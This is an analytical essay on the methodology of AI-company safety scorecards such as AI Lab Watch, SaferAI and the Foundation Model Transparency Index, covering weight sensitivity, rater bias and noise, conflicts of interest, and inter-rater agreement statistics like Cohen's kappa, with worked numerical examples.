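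For AI Lab Watch, it is better to leave the scores as they are and publish the effective weights beside the stated ones. If a rater tried to fix the mismatch by stretching every category so that the best company gets 100 and the worst gets 0, DeepMind's 8% for scheming would become 100 and Anthropic's 4% would become 33. Under the published weights, Anthropic's total would then be 78, DeepMind's 74 and OpenAI's 46. Differences of a few points between companies that have done almost nothing would decide much of the result, and the leaders would look as though they were doing well.

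### How much would have to change

The simplest test is to find what change in the weights would reverse the order of two companies. DeepMind leads OpenAI by 2.1 points. It scores higher on planning (26 against 0) and lower on information sharing (13 against 32). Each point of weight moved from planning to information sharing cuts its lead by 0.45 points, so moving 4.7 points would tie the two companies. Planning would then count for about 1% and information sharing for about 13%. Most people would probably find those weights strange, but smaller changes to several weights could have the same effect. DeepMind is certain to stay ahead only if no weight changes by more than about 23% of its value, which for risk assessment means a weight between roughly 21 and 33.

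Anthropic's first place is much more secure. It scores higher than every company except DeepMind in all seven categories, so no choice of weights could put OpenAI or any of the others above it. DeepMind scores higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, which together have 39% of the weight. Those three categories would need about 77% of the weight for DeepMind to take first place, if the proportions within the three and within the other four stayed the same.

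SaferAI's ranking is less secure at the top. Stelling and colleagues give their four areas equal weight, which puts Anthropic at 34% and OpenAI at 33%. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, while Anthropic scores higher on treating risks and on governance. Moving about five points of weight from governance to risk analysis would tie the two companies. Stelling and colleagues publish the full table, so anyone can check this, but a headline that Anthropic came first would mostly reflect the choice of equal weights.

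**Errors in the scores can matter more than the weights.** OpenAI got 34% for risk assessment, and 42% would have closed the gap with DeepMind. Two careful people could easily differ by eight points on a category that broad. Stein-Perlman's own revisions moved the gap by a similar amount. Between July and September he kept the weights the same, but DeepMind's lead fell from 3.6 points to 2.1 because he raised OpenAI's scores for risk assessment and misuse prevention and lowered DeepMind's for safety research. He may have had good reasons for each change.

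These figures are imprecise because the site rounded category scores to whole numbers. In the worst case, the true gap between DeepMind and OpenAI could be from 1.1 to 3.1 points. Closing it could then require moving as little as 2.5 points of weight from planning to information sharing, or as much as 7, which is more than planning's entire weight. But rounding errors mostly cancel out, so the calculated gap is probably right to within about 0.3 points. The order of Meta and xAI under equal weights is less certain, because they are only 0.6 points apart.

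Changing the type of average can have a bigger effect than changing the weights. A weighted average lets a company offset a terrible score with a good one. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together instead of adding them, penalises uneven results. Under the published weights, it gives Anthropic 16.4 and DeepMind 14.3. The other five companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek, all tie at 0 because each has at least one score of zero.

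That is too harsh for a scorecard where a zero may only mean that the rater found no evidence. Adeleke and colleagues soften the effect by adding 50 to every score before multiplying and subtracting 50 at the end, and doing this to AI Lab Watch's scores restores the original order. Still, it is fair to ask whether excellent research should make up for having almost no preparation against model theft. Someone who thinks it shouldn't could keep the ordinary average but deny a good overall grade to any company that scores below, say, 10% on security.

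### Trying thousands of weights

Changing one weight at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Random reweighting avoids this. The rater draws a new set of weights at random, recalculates the totals, notes the ranking, and repeats this thousands of times, which a spreadsheet can do in a few seconds. The share of draws in which two companies swap places shows how much their order depends on the weights.

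The result depends heavily on which weights the rater allows. The table compares two versions for AI Lab Watch. The first treats every possible split of the 100% as equally likely, including splits that hardly anyone would defend. The second multiplies each published weight by its own random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, then rescales the results to total 100%.

| Change in the order | Any weights | Weights near the published ones |
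|---|---|---|
| DeepMind passes Anthropic | 6% | 0% |
| OpenAI passes DeepMind | 24% | about 2% |
| xAI passes Meta | 55% | about 19% |

Anthropic stays first under both versions. The order of Meta and xAI is close to 50-50 if the weights can be anything, because Meta's points come mainly from safety research and xAI's mainly from information sharing. For DeepMind and OpenAI, a rater who wanted the ranking to look solid could report 2%, and a critic could report 24%. It would be more honest to choose the range before running the test and explain why it is reasonable, for instance by basing it on the spread of answers from the five people who divided up the 100 points.

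Two indices from 2026 include broader checks. Adeleke and colleagues calculated 47 alternative rankings, varying how they put the indicators on a common scale and combined them, and whether they used their own weights, equal weights or random ones. The top and bottom of the table barely moved. Norway was first in every ranking they used for its published range, and South Sudan was always last. The middle was much less stable. China ranked 42nd, with a range of 40th to 72nd, and South Africa 77th, with a range of 48th to 79th. About a third of the countries moved more than ten places under at least one of the simpler alternatives.

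Even those ranges are somewhat narrow. Adeleke and colleagues based them on 15 of the 47 alternatives, leaving out the geometric means and several other methods that changed the ranking most, and then dropped each country's highest and lowest result. They disclose these choices and argue that the remaining methods are closer to how they built the index. Still, the range for China is best read as a minimum.

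Rost (2026), in *The Sentience Readiness Index*, found that the weights hardly affected the ranking. The index scores 31 jurisdictions on how prepared they are for the possibility that AI systems might become sentient, using six categories weighted at 15% or 20%. Language models proposed the scores and people reviewed them. Under equal weights, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.995 with the original and only one jurisdiction changed tier, but this was a weak test because the published weights were already nearly equal. Giving two categories 30% each and the other four 10% each moved ten jurisdictions into a different tier, though the correlation was still 0.957. One would expect such high correlations when jurisdictions that do well in one category tend to do well in the others.

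The scoring was much less stable. Rost found that the totals of the 15 jurisdictions scored in at least three rounds had an average standard deviation of 4.4 points between rounds. The Netherlands ranged from 30 to 50, enough to move it from 19th to first if the other jurisdictions kept their published scores. Rost therefore advises readers to rely on the broad tiers and treat ranks within them as only indicative. If AI Lab Watch's totals had been even half as noisy, the 2.1-point gap between DeepMind and OpenAI would have meant very little. A lone rater who has time for only one check should probably re-score some companies rather than try new weights.

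A ranking that passes all these tests can still be wrong, because if the scorecard left out something essential, every set of weights would leave it out too. The OECD similarly says that robustness can't replace a sound idea of what the index is supposed to measure.

### Whether to publish a total

Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" on his rebuilt site, but he considered them much better than nothing or any existing substitute. Anders Lindström, the commenter who wanted to know what a score of 37% meant, called it "silly to give a score based on guesswork" and asked Stein-Perlman to skip the percentages, but acknowledged that a lot of people disagreed. One of the site's designers recommended paying attention to the rows where companies' scores differed most. This is good advice because those rows usually determine the ranking.

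The OECD is closer to Stein-Perlman, arguing that the lack of an objective way to set weights doesn't invalidate an index as long as the whole process is transparent. A rater who accepts this still has to decide how precisely to report the result, and there are several alternatives to a single number.

A range shows how uncertain a result is. The US National Academies calculated 500 rankings for each doctoral programme they assessed and used the range covering the middle half. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* also proposes a range, but to account for missing evidence, in an index of how far AI developers let affected people influence their systems. The low end counts every unknown item as 0, the high end counts every unknown item as 1, and a figure in between leaves unknown items out.

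But ranges that allow for the unknown items can be too wide to be useful. Mushkani leaves those items out and gives OpenAI 0.32, with evidence on about 40% of the indicators, and Anthropic 0.20, with evidence on about 28%. If the gaps are spread evenly, OpenAI's range runs from about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's from about 0.06 to 0.78. Readers would learn mainly that nobody knows how the two companies compare. That may well be the right conclusion, but few journalists would report it.

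Bands such as letter grades hide small differences, which is good when the differences are mostly noise, but two nearly equal scores can get different grades if a boundary falls between them. In its Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute scored companies on a scale where an A is 4.0. DeepSeek got a D with 1.02 and Alibaba a D- with 0.98, a difference of only 0.04. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, although their scores of 2.67 and 2.31 were 0.36 apart. The institute printed the scores under the grades, so readers could at least see how close the companies were.

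A lone rater can reduce this problem by putting the boundaries where the gaps are widest. AI Lab Watch's final scores fall into three groups: Anthropic at the top, DeepMind and OpenAI some way behind, and the other four, all below 6%. OpenAI scores at least as well as Meta and xAI in every category, so no choice of weights could move either of them above it. The groups give less detail than a ranking from first to seventh, but the evidence supports them much better.

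Publishing only the category scores avoids the weighting problem. Readers could still see that Anthropic beats OpenAI in every category, and that whether it beats DeepMind depends on what they care about. But somebody else may add up the columns and publish the result, most likely with equal weights, and xAI would then move above Meta because of a choice nobody had thought about. For that reason alone, a rater who has a considered view of what matters should probably publish a total, but display the category scores more prominently.

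The last option is to let readers set the weights themselves. Soon after AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, a commenter asked for a way to experiment with its scores, for people who thought, say, that one area of research should count for more or that Meta deserved 0% for training. The commenter said a spreadsheet would be enough. Stein-Perlman said he would make a simple one straight away, and posted it in the same thread. Some of its totals were a point higher than the site's, which he thought was probably because the site rounded down.

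A spreadsheet like this takes very little work to make and lets people argue about something they can check. It works best if readers can change the scores as well as the weights, as the commenter wanted. Someone who disagreed with the September table could then enter 42% for OpenAI's risk assessment, see OpenAI tie with DeepMind, and return to the evidence to decide whether 34% or 42% was more accurate.

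## Scoring alone: typical errors and the checks one person can run

Five mistakes are common when one person scores every company. A rater who goes back to the evidence to decide whether OpenAI deserves 34% or 42% may repeat the mistake behind the original score. Most of the five produce a visible pattern in the table of scores, although real differences between companies can produce the same pattern.

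### Five errors and how they look in the scores

A rater can be too severe or too lenient with every company. In July 2025, 18 of the 49 category scores on AI Lab Watch were zero, and all seven companies scored between 2% and 8% for preventing scheming. Stein-Perlman may have been too severe, or the companies may have done almost nothing. Severity usually doesn't change the companies' ranking, but it can hide differences at the bottom of the scale. For example, five companies tied at 0% for extreme security, and a milder rater might have found differences between them. Severity also affects claims about the whole industry, such as a headline that every company is failing, because these depend on the scores themselves rather than the ranking.

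A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall view of a company influences its scores on separate criteria. Someone who admires a company's research, for example, may read its vague sentence about audits generously. A company's scores then tend to be all high or all low, depending on whether the rater likes it. On AI Lab Watch, the scores for risk assessment and for boosting safety research had a correlation of 0.90 across the seven companies, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. A halo could explain this, but so could some companies taking safety seriously and therefore doing both. Other scores are evidence against a strong halo, since xAI got 0% for research but 28% for sharing information about risks, close to OpenAI's 32%.

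Drift is a gradual change in the rater's standards, caused by tiredness or by later documents changing what the rater counts as good. If a rater scores seven companies in turn and gets one point stricter each time, the last company gets six points less than the first for the same evidence, nearly three times the gap between DeepMind and OpenAI in AI Lab Watch's final scores. The rater can detect drift by recording the order in which they score the companies and then sorting the scores by that order.

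Uneven knowledge of the companies is harder to spot. A person who reads AI safety forums in English will know about an obscure Anthropic blog post but miss the equivalent from DeepSeek. The familiar company ends up with longer notes, more sources and fewer entries marked "not found". A rater can log the documents read and the time spent on each company, then check whether the companies that got more attention also scored higher. Wan and colleagues used AI agents to look for disclosures they had missed while compiling the transparency index, then checked every find by hand. The agents helped but could not replace the manual search.

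The last error is to assume that a company doesn't do something because it hasn't published anything about it. The transparency index gives a rough idea of how much companies leave unpublished. In 2024 its researchers began asking companies for reports instead of relying on public information, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Until that information was published, zeros were the right scores for transparency, but some of them would have been wrong on a safety scorecard. In the table, this error looks much like a halo effect, because a company that publishes little gets low scores on many unrelated criteria.

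### Which errors change the ranking

*Noise*, the 2021 book by Sibony, Sunstein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, divides the variation between judges into three kinds. Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one judge is tougher than another on everybody. Pattern noise is the disagreement about particular cases that remains after allowing for those averages, for example because one judge is lenient with young offenders. Occasion noise is how much one person's judgement of the same case varies from day to day. In one study of criminal judges, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

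Suppose the invented raters Anna and Ben give total scores to Northgate and two other invented companies. The last two columns show what their scores would have been if Anna had simply scored every company ten points higher than Ben did.

| Company | Anna | Ben | Anna, level noise only | Ben, level noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 70 | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Eastmoor | 50 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
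| Westlake | 45 | 45 | 50 | 40 |
| Average | 55 | 45 | 55 | 45 |

With level noise alone, both raters would put the companies in the same order. In their real scores, Anna puts Northgate first and Ben puts it last. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the formula for splitting the total:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each rater's score for Northgate is 15 points from the average of their two scores, and they agree on the other two companies, so system noise² is (15² + 0 + 0) / 3 = 75. Each rater's average across the three companies is 5 points from the overall average, so level noise² is 25. The remaining 50 is pattern noise². The article counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise. If Anna scored Northgate again next month and gave it 60, that would show that some of her disagreement with Ben was occasion noise.

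Pattern noise and occasion noise can both reorder companies. Level noise can't when one person scores every company, except where scores hit the top or bottom of the scale. It can when different people score different companies, because a company assigned to a tough rater would rank lower than it should. SaferAI avoided this by having each researcher score whole areas for all twelve companies, so a tough governance rater would have lowered all twelve governance scores.

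Measuring level noise and pattern noise takes several people who judge the same cases. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* did this for two tests of AI systems' common sense and found enough disagreement among the human labellers to change the measured performance of ChatGPT. A lone rater has no one else's scores to compare with her own, so Anna can't separate her generosity to Northgate from the rest of her scoring. The only noise she can measure by herself is occasion noise.

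### What six rating agencies disagreed about

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) is the closest large study of disagreement about companies. It compared six agencies' ESG ratings, which investors use to judge firms' environmental, social and governance conduct, across the 924 firms that all six rated in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings. For governance alone, the average was only 0.30. A firm in one agency's top 10% could be below average for another.

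To find the cause, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water use or lobbying, and estimated how much weight each agency gave each category. They then split the disagreement between every pair of agencies into three parts. Scope is the disagreement from categories that only one of the two agencies covers. Measurement is the disagreement on categories both agencies cover when their scores are given the same weights. The rest comes from differences in the agencies' weights.

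Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weights for only 6%. With a different statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weights still mattered little. The agencies disagreed even about plain facts, such as whether a firm has separate people as chief executive and chair, where their scores had a correlation of just 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so firms that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

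Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, which they call a rater effect. The firm's identity explained 22% of the variation in category scores, and adding which agency had scored which firm raised this to 38%. The increase was still 15 points after they allowed for firms being better in some categories than in others. They suggest that agencies may assign analysts to firms instead of topics, so that one analyst's general opinion of a firm affects all its scores. Another possible cause came up in their discussions with S&P Global. Some agencies won't give a good score on an indicator if the firm has left that question blank, and a firm that skips one question may well skip others.

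The exact percentages probably don't carry over to AI scorecards. "Measurement" in this study includes using different indicators for the same topic, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases, so the 56% isn't all misjudgement. Each agency also has many analysts and rated between 1,665 and 9,662 firms in different industries, whereas AI Lab Watch covered seven companies in one industry. The smaller scope may make agreement easier, but one wrong score can affect a larger part of the ranking.

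The small share for weights is more likely to hold, because in AI Lab Watch's own numbers, changing one score by eight points could matter as much as using a rather strange set of weights. The rater effect could easily be stronger on a one-person scorecard, where the same overall impression of a company affects all its scores, but nobody seems to have measured it there.

Ratings can still be useful when raters disagree this much. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found that noisy ESG scores contain a signal, especially about stock returns. They oppose forcing the agencies to use one standard, since that would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for firms to manipulate.

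### The checks, in order

The rater should finish the rubric and publish a dated copy before scoring anyone. Otherwise, they may be tempted to adjust a criterion after seeing a respected company do badly on it. Some changes will still be necessary, and after each one the rater should re-score every company on that criterion. When companies revised their frameworks during SaferAI's assessment, Stelling and colleagues similarly re-scored the affected criteria, then rechecked the other companies' scores for consistency.

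The next step is to score one criterion across all the companies before moving to the next, with the companies in a new random order each time. This makes the rater's opinion of a company less likely to influence all its scores. It also removes most of the effect of drift on comparisons between companies. If the rater gets stricter over a week, later criteria get lower scores, but no company is marked down more than the others. The rater has to switch between documents a lot, but can reduce this by first collecting the relevant quotations for each criterion in a spreadsheet.

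Once the quotations are in a spreadsheet, a friend or a language model can replace the names of companies and products. This won't always hide the company, because a phrase like "responsible scaling policy" identifies Anthropic, and the person who collected the quotations will remember some of them. It works best for short passages on narrow criteria. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* uses fingerprint analysts to distinguish noise from bias. It is noise if an analyst who sees only the print changes their mind on a second look, and bias if they change it after hearing about the ballistics evidence. A company's reputation could bias a rater in the same way.

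Several weeks later, the rater should draw a random sample of scores, hide the old numbers and score the same evidence again. An invented sample of ten might look like this:

| Sampled score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First time | 60 | 25 | 40 | 75 | 10 | 50 | 30 | 0 | 45 | 65 | 40 |
| Six weeks later | 50 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 55 | 20 | 0 | 35 | 60 | 36 |
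| Change | −10 | +5 | 0 | −15 | 0 | +5 | −10 | 0 | −10 | −5 | −4 |

The scores fell by 4 points on average, so the rater may have become stricter, but with ten scores the drop could be due to chance. The standard deviation of the changes is 7 points. Each change is the difference between two noisy scores, so the noise in a single score is 7 / √2, or about 5 points.

Suppose each total is the plain average of 20 criteria and the errors are independent. The noise in a total is then 5 / √20, or about 1.1 points, and the noise in the gap between two companies is about 1.6 points. If two companies are two points apart, scoring everything again would reverse their order about one time in five, so the rater should probably report them as tied.

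The rater needs to rescore without seeing the old scores, because people tend to stick to what they wrote before. Between July and September 2025, Stein-Perlman updated five of AI Lab Watch's seven categories. Of the 35 scores in those categories, 22 stayed the same and the other 13 moved by at most five points. These differences don't measure his occasion noise, because some of the evidence had changed and he could presumably see the July scores.

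The last error to test for is the halo effect, which a high correlation between criteria isn't enough to prove. One test uses criteria that leave almost no room for opinion, such as whether a company has published a policy. If a company scores much higher on the judgement-heavy criteria than others with similar scores on the factual ones, the rater should reread its evidence. A second test is possible if company names were hidden when the sample was rescored. If one company's scores fell much further than the rest, that would suggest its name had raised its original scores.

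SaferAI's published scores allow a rough version of a third test, because one researcher gave the first scores in three areas and another did so for governance. If a strong halo effect shaped the first researcher's scores, those three areas should correlate more with each other than with governance. The average correlation is 0.67 among the three areas and 0.53 between them and governance. But almost all of the difference comes from risk identification and risk analysis, two closely related subjects with a correlation of 0.91. Without that pair, the first average falls to 0.55. This suggests the halo effect was small, although the two reviewers who later checked all the scores may have removed some of it.

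### Why a stable bias survives

All these checks can miss a preference that the rater holds steadily, such as Anna's 25 extra points for Northgate. Each score is the sum of three things:

score = what the evidence deserves + the rater's lean towards that company + occasion noise

When Anna subtracts her first score from her second, the deserved score and the lean cancel, leaving only the noise. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* cites Kahneman and his co-authors for the same point, that noise shows there is error, but judgements can be wrong even without it.

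The other checks have similar gaps. Anna wrote the rubric, so it may favour the kind of company she likes. Hiding names removes a preference based on the name, but not a preference for a writing style or a theory of what makes AI safe. The halo tests detect scores that are out of line with a company's other scores, so they miss a bias that raises every score equally.

### Ties to the companies

One reader of AI Lab Watch's launch post wrote that people who worry about existential risk from AI are often accused of supporting Anthropic for social reasons. The reader thought the accusation had some merit, because many of these people can't explain in detail how Anthropic differs from OpenAI, and hoped the site would give them better reasons.

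Anthropic came first on AI Lab Watch and leads SaferAI's ratings. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), it was first or joint first in all six areas. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people with similar worries about AI run all three projects. The transparency index is a somewhat better test, because it has a different purpose and a university team. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on all but two of the indicators where OpenAI did, and on some where OpenAI didn't. But both were in the middle group, far below IBM's 95 out of 100. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI therefore doesn't seem to be just favouritism, but the index measures transparency rather than safety, and a rater's bias towards Anthropic could still explain part of the lead on any one scorecard.

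SaferAI's help with G42's safety framework shows how a rater's tie to a company can affect scores even if everyone is honest. G42 got 38% for governance, second to Anthropic's 49%. SaferAI's researchers probably based their advice and their scoring criteria on the same ideas about good risk management, so G42 could score well without anyone being generous. SaferAI discloses the tie in a footnote, but disclosure doesn't correct for this effect. The simplest correction is to also show the ranking without G42, which moves Meta up to third.

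Kevin Klyman, a lead author of the transparency index, started a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies the index scores. Wan and colleagues state that the team had finalised all scores before then, that he took no part afterwards, and that another lead author, Rishi Bommasani, independently reviewed his contributions. The review is the most useful of these safeguards, because people usually apply for a job well before they start it. A lone rater has no colleague to do such a review, so one who begins talking to an AI company about a job should say so at once and either stop scoring that company or mark its scores as affected.

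Disclosure also has to be easy to find. Stein-Perlman declared at the launch that the project had no affiliations. A year later, a commenter on the rebuilt scorecard admitted having thought that Stein-Perlman and Anthropic's Zac Hatfield-Dodds were the same person. A short statement beside the scores would have prevented this. It should list jobs, funding, investments, advice given and close friends at each company, with "none" where there are none.

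### Comparing one scorecard with another

A rater working alone can easily check their scores against other people's scorecards. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch both rate six companies. The table also shows grades from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | SaferAI (rank) | AI Lab Watch, September 2025 (rank) | Rank difference, squared | Future of Life Institute |
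|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1) | 28.2% (1) | 0 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | 33% (2) | 18.4% (3) | 1 | 2.31 |
| Meta | 21% (3) | 5.5% (4) | 1 | 1.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4) | 20.5% (2) | 4 | 2.08 |
| Microsoft | 18% (5) | 2.6% (6) | 1 | not rated |
| xAI | 16% (6) | 4.4% (5) | 1 | 1.17 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are, from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for a perfect match. For n companies it is:

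1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the formula gives a correlation of 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) = 0.77. Two random orderings of six companies would agree at least this well about 5% of the time. With so few companies, a small change in the ratings can noticeably change the correlation. If Meta and DeepMind, which are one point apart in SaferAI's ratings, swapped places there, it would rise to 0.89.

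For the five companies on all three scorecards, the institute's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with AI Lab Watch's and 0.7 with SaferAI's. The three rankings are not fully independent, because the institute used evidence that AI Lab Watch and SaferAI had collected.

The biggest disagreement is about Meta, which AI Lab Watch puts 15 points behind DeepMind and SaferAI puts one point ahead. AI Lab Watch's weights can't be the reason, since it scores DeepMind higher than Meta in all seven categories. SaferAI's ranking of the two does depend on its weights. Raising the weight of risk treatment from 25% to about 32% would put DeepMind ahead.

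Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to AI Lab Watch's wider scope, since it also credits safety research. A simple way to test part of this explanation is to remove the research category from AI Lab Watch's final scores. OpenAI then moves just ahead of DeepMind, 15.6% to 15.3%, as in SaferAI's ranking. But Meta drops to 2.4%, below xAI, and the overall rank correlation falls slightly, to 0.71. The research category therefore doesn't explain why Meta does so much worse on AI Lab Watch.

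A narrower difference in scope may explain more of it. AI Lab Watch's risk assessment category covers whether companies actually run tests and experiments for dangerous capabilities, and DeepMind got 29% to Meta's 6%. SaferAI's risk analysis area covers what a company's framework says about thresholds and acceptable risk, and Meta got 27% to DeepMind's 21%. We would see this pattern if Meta were better at writing its framework than at testing. Some of the gap may still come from judgement, since SaferAI marked DeepMind down for phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary", which another rater might have minded less.

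To tell severity from a lean, a rater has to apply the same criteria to the same documents as another rater. A lone rater can do this because SaferAI published the quotations and reasons behind all 780 of its scores. The rater could pick five criteria for each of the six companies, score the quotations, and only then look up SaferAI's scores. A similar gap for every company would point to severity, and a much larger gap for one company would point to a lean. With thirty scores, this check could detect only a large lean, and it could not detect any lean that SaferAI's researchers share.

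## Adding a second rater and measuring agreement

A second person who scores the same companies with the same rubric can reveal a bias that Anna can't find alone. If Ben's scores are close to hers for every company except Northgate, which he scores 25 points lower, one of them is probably biased for or against that company, and they know which scores to discuss. The main drawback is the time this takes. In 2025, Wan and colleagues had two people score each of 1,300 company-indicator pairs, which took them July and August.

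### Choosing and preparing the second rater

Few lone raters can persuade someone to repeat the whole job, but a second rating of even a sample is useful. The rater can pick ten criteria at random and ask the second person to score every company on each. With seven companies, that means 70 scores but only ten rules to learn. If the two agree on 85% of 70 yes-or-no scores, their agreement on the full scorecard is probably between 77% and 93%. That estimate is imprecise, but it will reveal a really bad rubric.

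The second person should also score anything that decides a close ranking, such as OpenAI's 34% for risk assessment on AI Lab Watch. These extra scores should not count toward the agreement figure, because the rater did not choose them at random.

The best second rater is someone who did not write the rubric. Both raters for the transparency index belonged to the team behind it, so they may have shared an understanding of the indicators that the written definitions don't convey. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that future editions might use scorers from outside the team. A friend who shares Anna's views on AI risk would probably also share some of her biases. Someone who thinks the risks are small would be a better test, if they are willing to apply the rubric as written.

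A rater who hasn't yet found a second rater should say so. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) reports a pilot that checks ten papers for practices such as independent verification. Navaie labels the results as one person's coding and plans to recruit an outside second coder for the full study.

Before the real scoring starts, the two raters should train together on evidence that won't count, such as the framework of a company the scorecard leaves out. They score a few criteria separately, compare scores, and talk through every difference. They have to write whatever they agree on into the rubric. If Anna and Ben remember that an unnamed testing firm doesn't count as an outside expert but don't write it down, they will agree with each other, but a third person using the same rubric may not agree with them.

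After training, the raters don't discuss the companies until both have finished scoring. Each keeps a separate spreadsheet and works through the companies in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't affect the same companies in both sets. Each also records a source and a reason for every score, as the transparency index's raters did in 2023, so that they can later discuss why their scores differ.

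They also have to decide whether to share the evidence. If Anna collects the documents and Ben scores from her folder, their agreement doesn't test whether she missed any documents. If they search separately, they test the search as well, but can't easily tell whether a disagreement comes from the search or the judgement. A good compromise is to search separately, pool what they find, and then score separately.

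### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of scores on which both raters gave the same answer. In the first transparency index, by Bommasani and colleagues, the two raters disagreed on 148 of 1,000 company-indicator pairs, so their percent agreement was 85.2%.

This sounds better than it is, because two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Suppose each rater gives a point to 34% of the pairs at random. Both would give the point 12% of the time (0.34 × 0.34) and withhold it 44% of the time (0.66 × 0.66), so they would agree on about 55% of the pairs by chance.

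Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67, which implies that chance agreement was about 0.55:

κ = (0.852 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.67

The raters therefore got about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For the two later editions, the researchers report the percentage but no kappa. The last two values in this table are estimates from the average scores, not published results.

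| Edition | Pairs scored | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 (estimate) |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | about 0.75 (estimate) |

The estimates assume that both raters gave points at the same rate. For 2025 that rate is about 31%, the average score before the companies replied. The average before replies is unknown for 2024, but the final average was 58%. Any starting average from 42% to 58% gives a kappa of 0.70 or 0.71. The same method gives 0.68 for 2023, close to the published figure.

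Conventions differ on whether 0.67 is good enough. Bommasani and colleagues call it "substantial", using a 1977 scale on which anything above about 0.6 earns that label. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, objects that this scale comes from behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. Caban proposes at least 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where a score decides whether a company may release a model. These thresholds are for a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, and are partly just round numbers. The 2023 index falls slightly short of the 0.70 threshold, while the 2025 index probably meets it.

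### What kappa hides

Kappa doesn't show whether the disagreements mostly go in one direction. Suppose Anna and Ben score 100 yes-or-no items. They both give the point on 30 and both withhold it on 55. If Anna alone gives the point on 7 of the other 15 and Ben alone gives it on 8, kappa is 0.68. If Anna alone gives the point on all 15, kappa is 0.69, even though her total is 15 points higher than Ben's.

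The raters should therefore also calculate the average gap between their scores for each company. Suppose Anna averages 27 points above Ben on Northgate and is within 3 points of him on every other company. If the gaps on individual criteria typically vary by about 15 points, an average over ten criteria has a margin of error (one standard error) of about 15 / √10, or 5 points. The raters could then easily detect a lean of 25 points, but not one of 5.

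Company totals can also be very uncertain even when kappa is good. The 148 disagreements in 2023 come to about 15 per company. If the two raters were equally likely to give the higher score in each disagreement, their totals for a company would typically differ by about 4 points (the square root of 15). OpenAI and Stability AI finished one point apart that year. Discussion between the raters presumably removed some of the errors, but a different pair of raters could easily have put the two companies in the opposite order.

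When nearly every company fails a criterion, kappa can be very low even though the raters almost always agree. Suppose that, on 100 items, both raters give 0 in 94 cases, Anna alone gives a point in three, and Ben alone gives a point in another three. They agree on 94% of the items, but kappa is slightly below zero. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because the raters never agreed that a company deserved a point. A scorecard on practices that hardly any company has adopted therefore needs to report both numbers, and preferably the full counts.

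**Graded scales need a weighted kappa.** The ordinary version treats 50 against 75 as the same kind of disagreement as 0 against 100. A weighted version uses the size of the gap:

weighted κ = 1 − (average gap between the raters / average gap expected by chance)

Suppose two raters score 20 criteria as 0, 50 or 100. Each gives 0 six times, 50 eight times and 100 six times, and they disagree on eight criteria. If their scores were paired at random, the expected average gap would be 42 points.

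| | All eight gaps are 50 points | All eight gaps are 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 60% | 60% |
| Average gap over all 20 criteria | 20 points | 40 points |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.52 | 0.05 |

Ordinary kappa doesn't distinguish between the raters in the first column, who differ in degree, and those in the second, who disagree completely about eight criteria. On SaferAI's seven-step scale, it makes sense to measure gaps in points rather than steps, because moving from 25 to 50 changes a company's total more than moving from 0 to 10. Caban recommends the intraclass correlation for scores that can take any value, and Krippendorff's alpha when some scores are missing.

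### Settling disagreements

The raters should save their original scores and calculate agreement before they discuss anything. Once they have talked, their scores are no longer independent, and the agreement figure would mostly show how well they compromise.

They can then go through the disagreements one at a time, a step called adjudication. It helps if the second rater speaks first, because a volunteer may otherwise defer to the person who runs the scorecard. Disagreements usually have one of three causes, and each cause needs a different remedy.

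Disagreements caused by **missed evidence** are the easiest to settle. Ben gave Northgate 0 for outside testing because he didn't see the paragraph on page 40. Anna shows it to him, he changes his score, and they record the page. Averaging their original scores would be a mistake, because Ben's was wrong.

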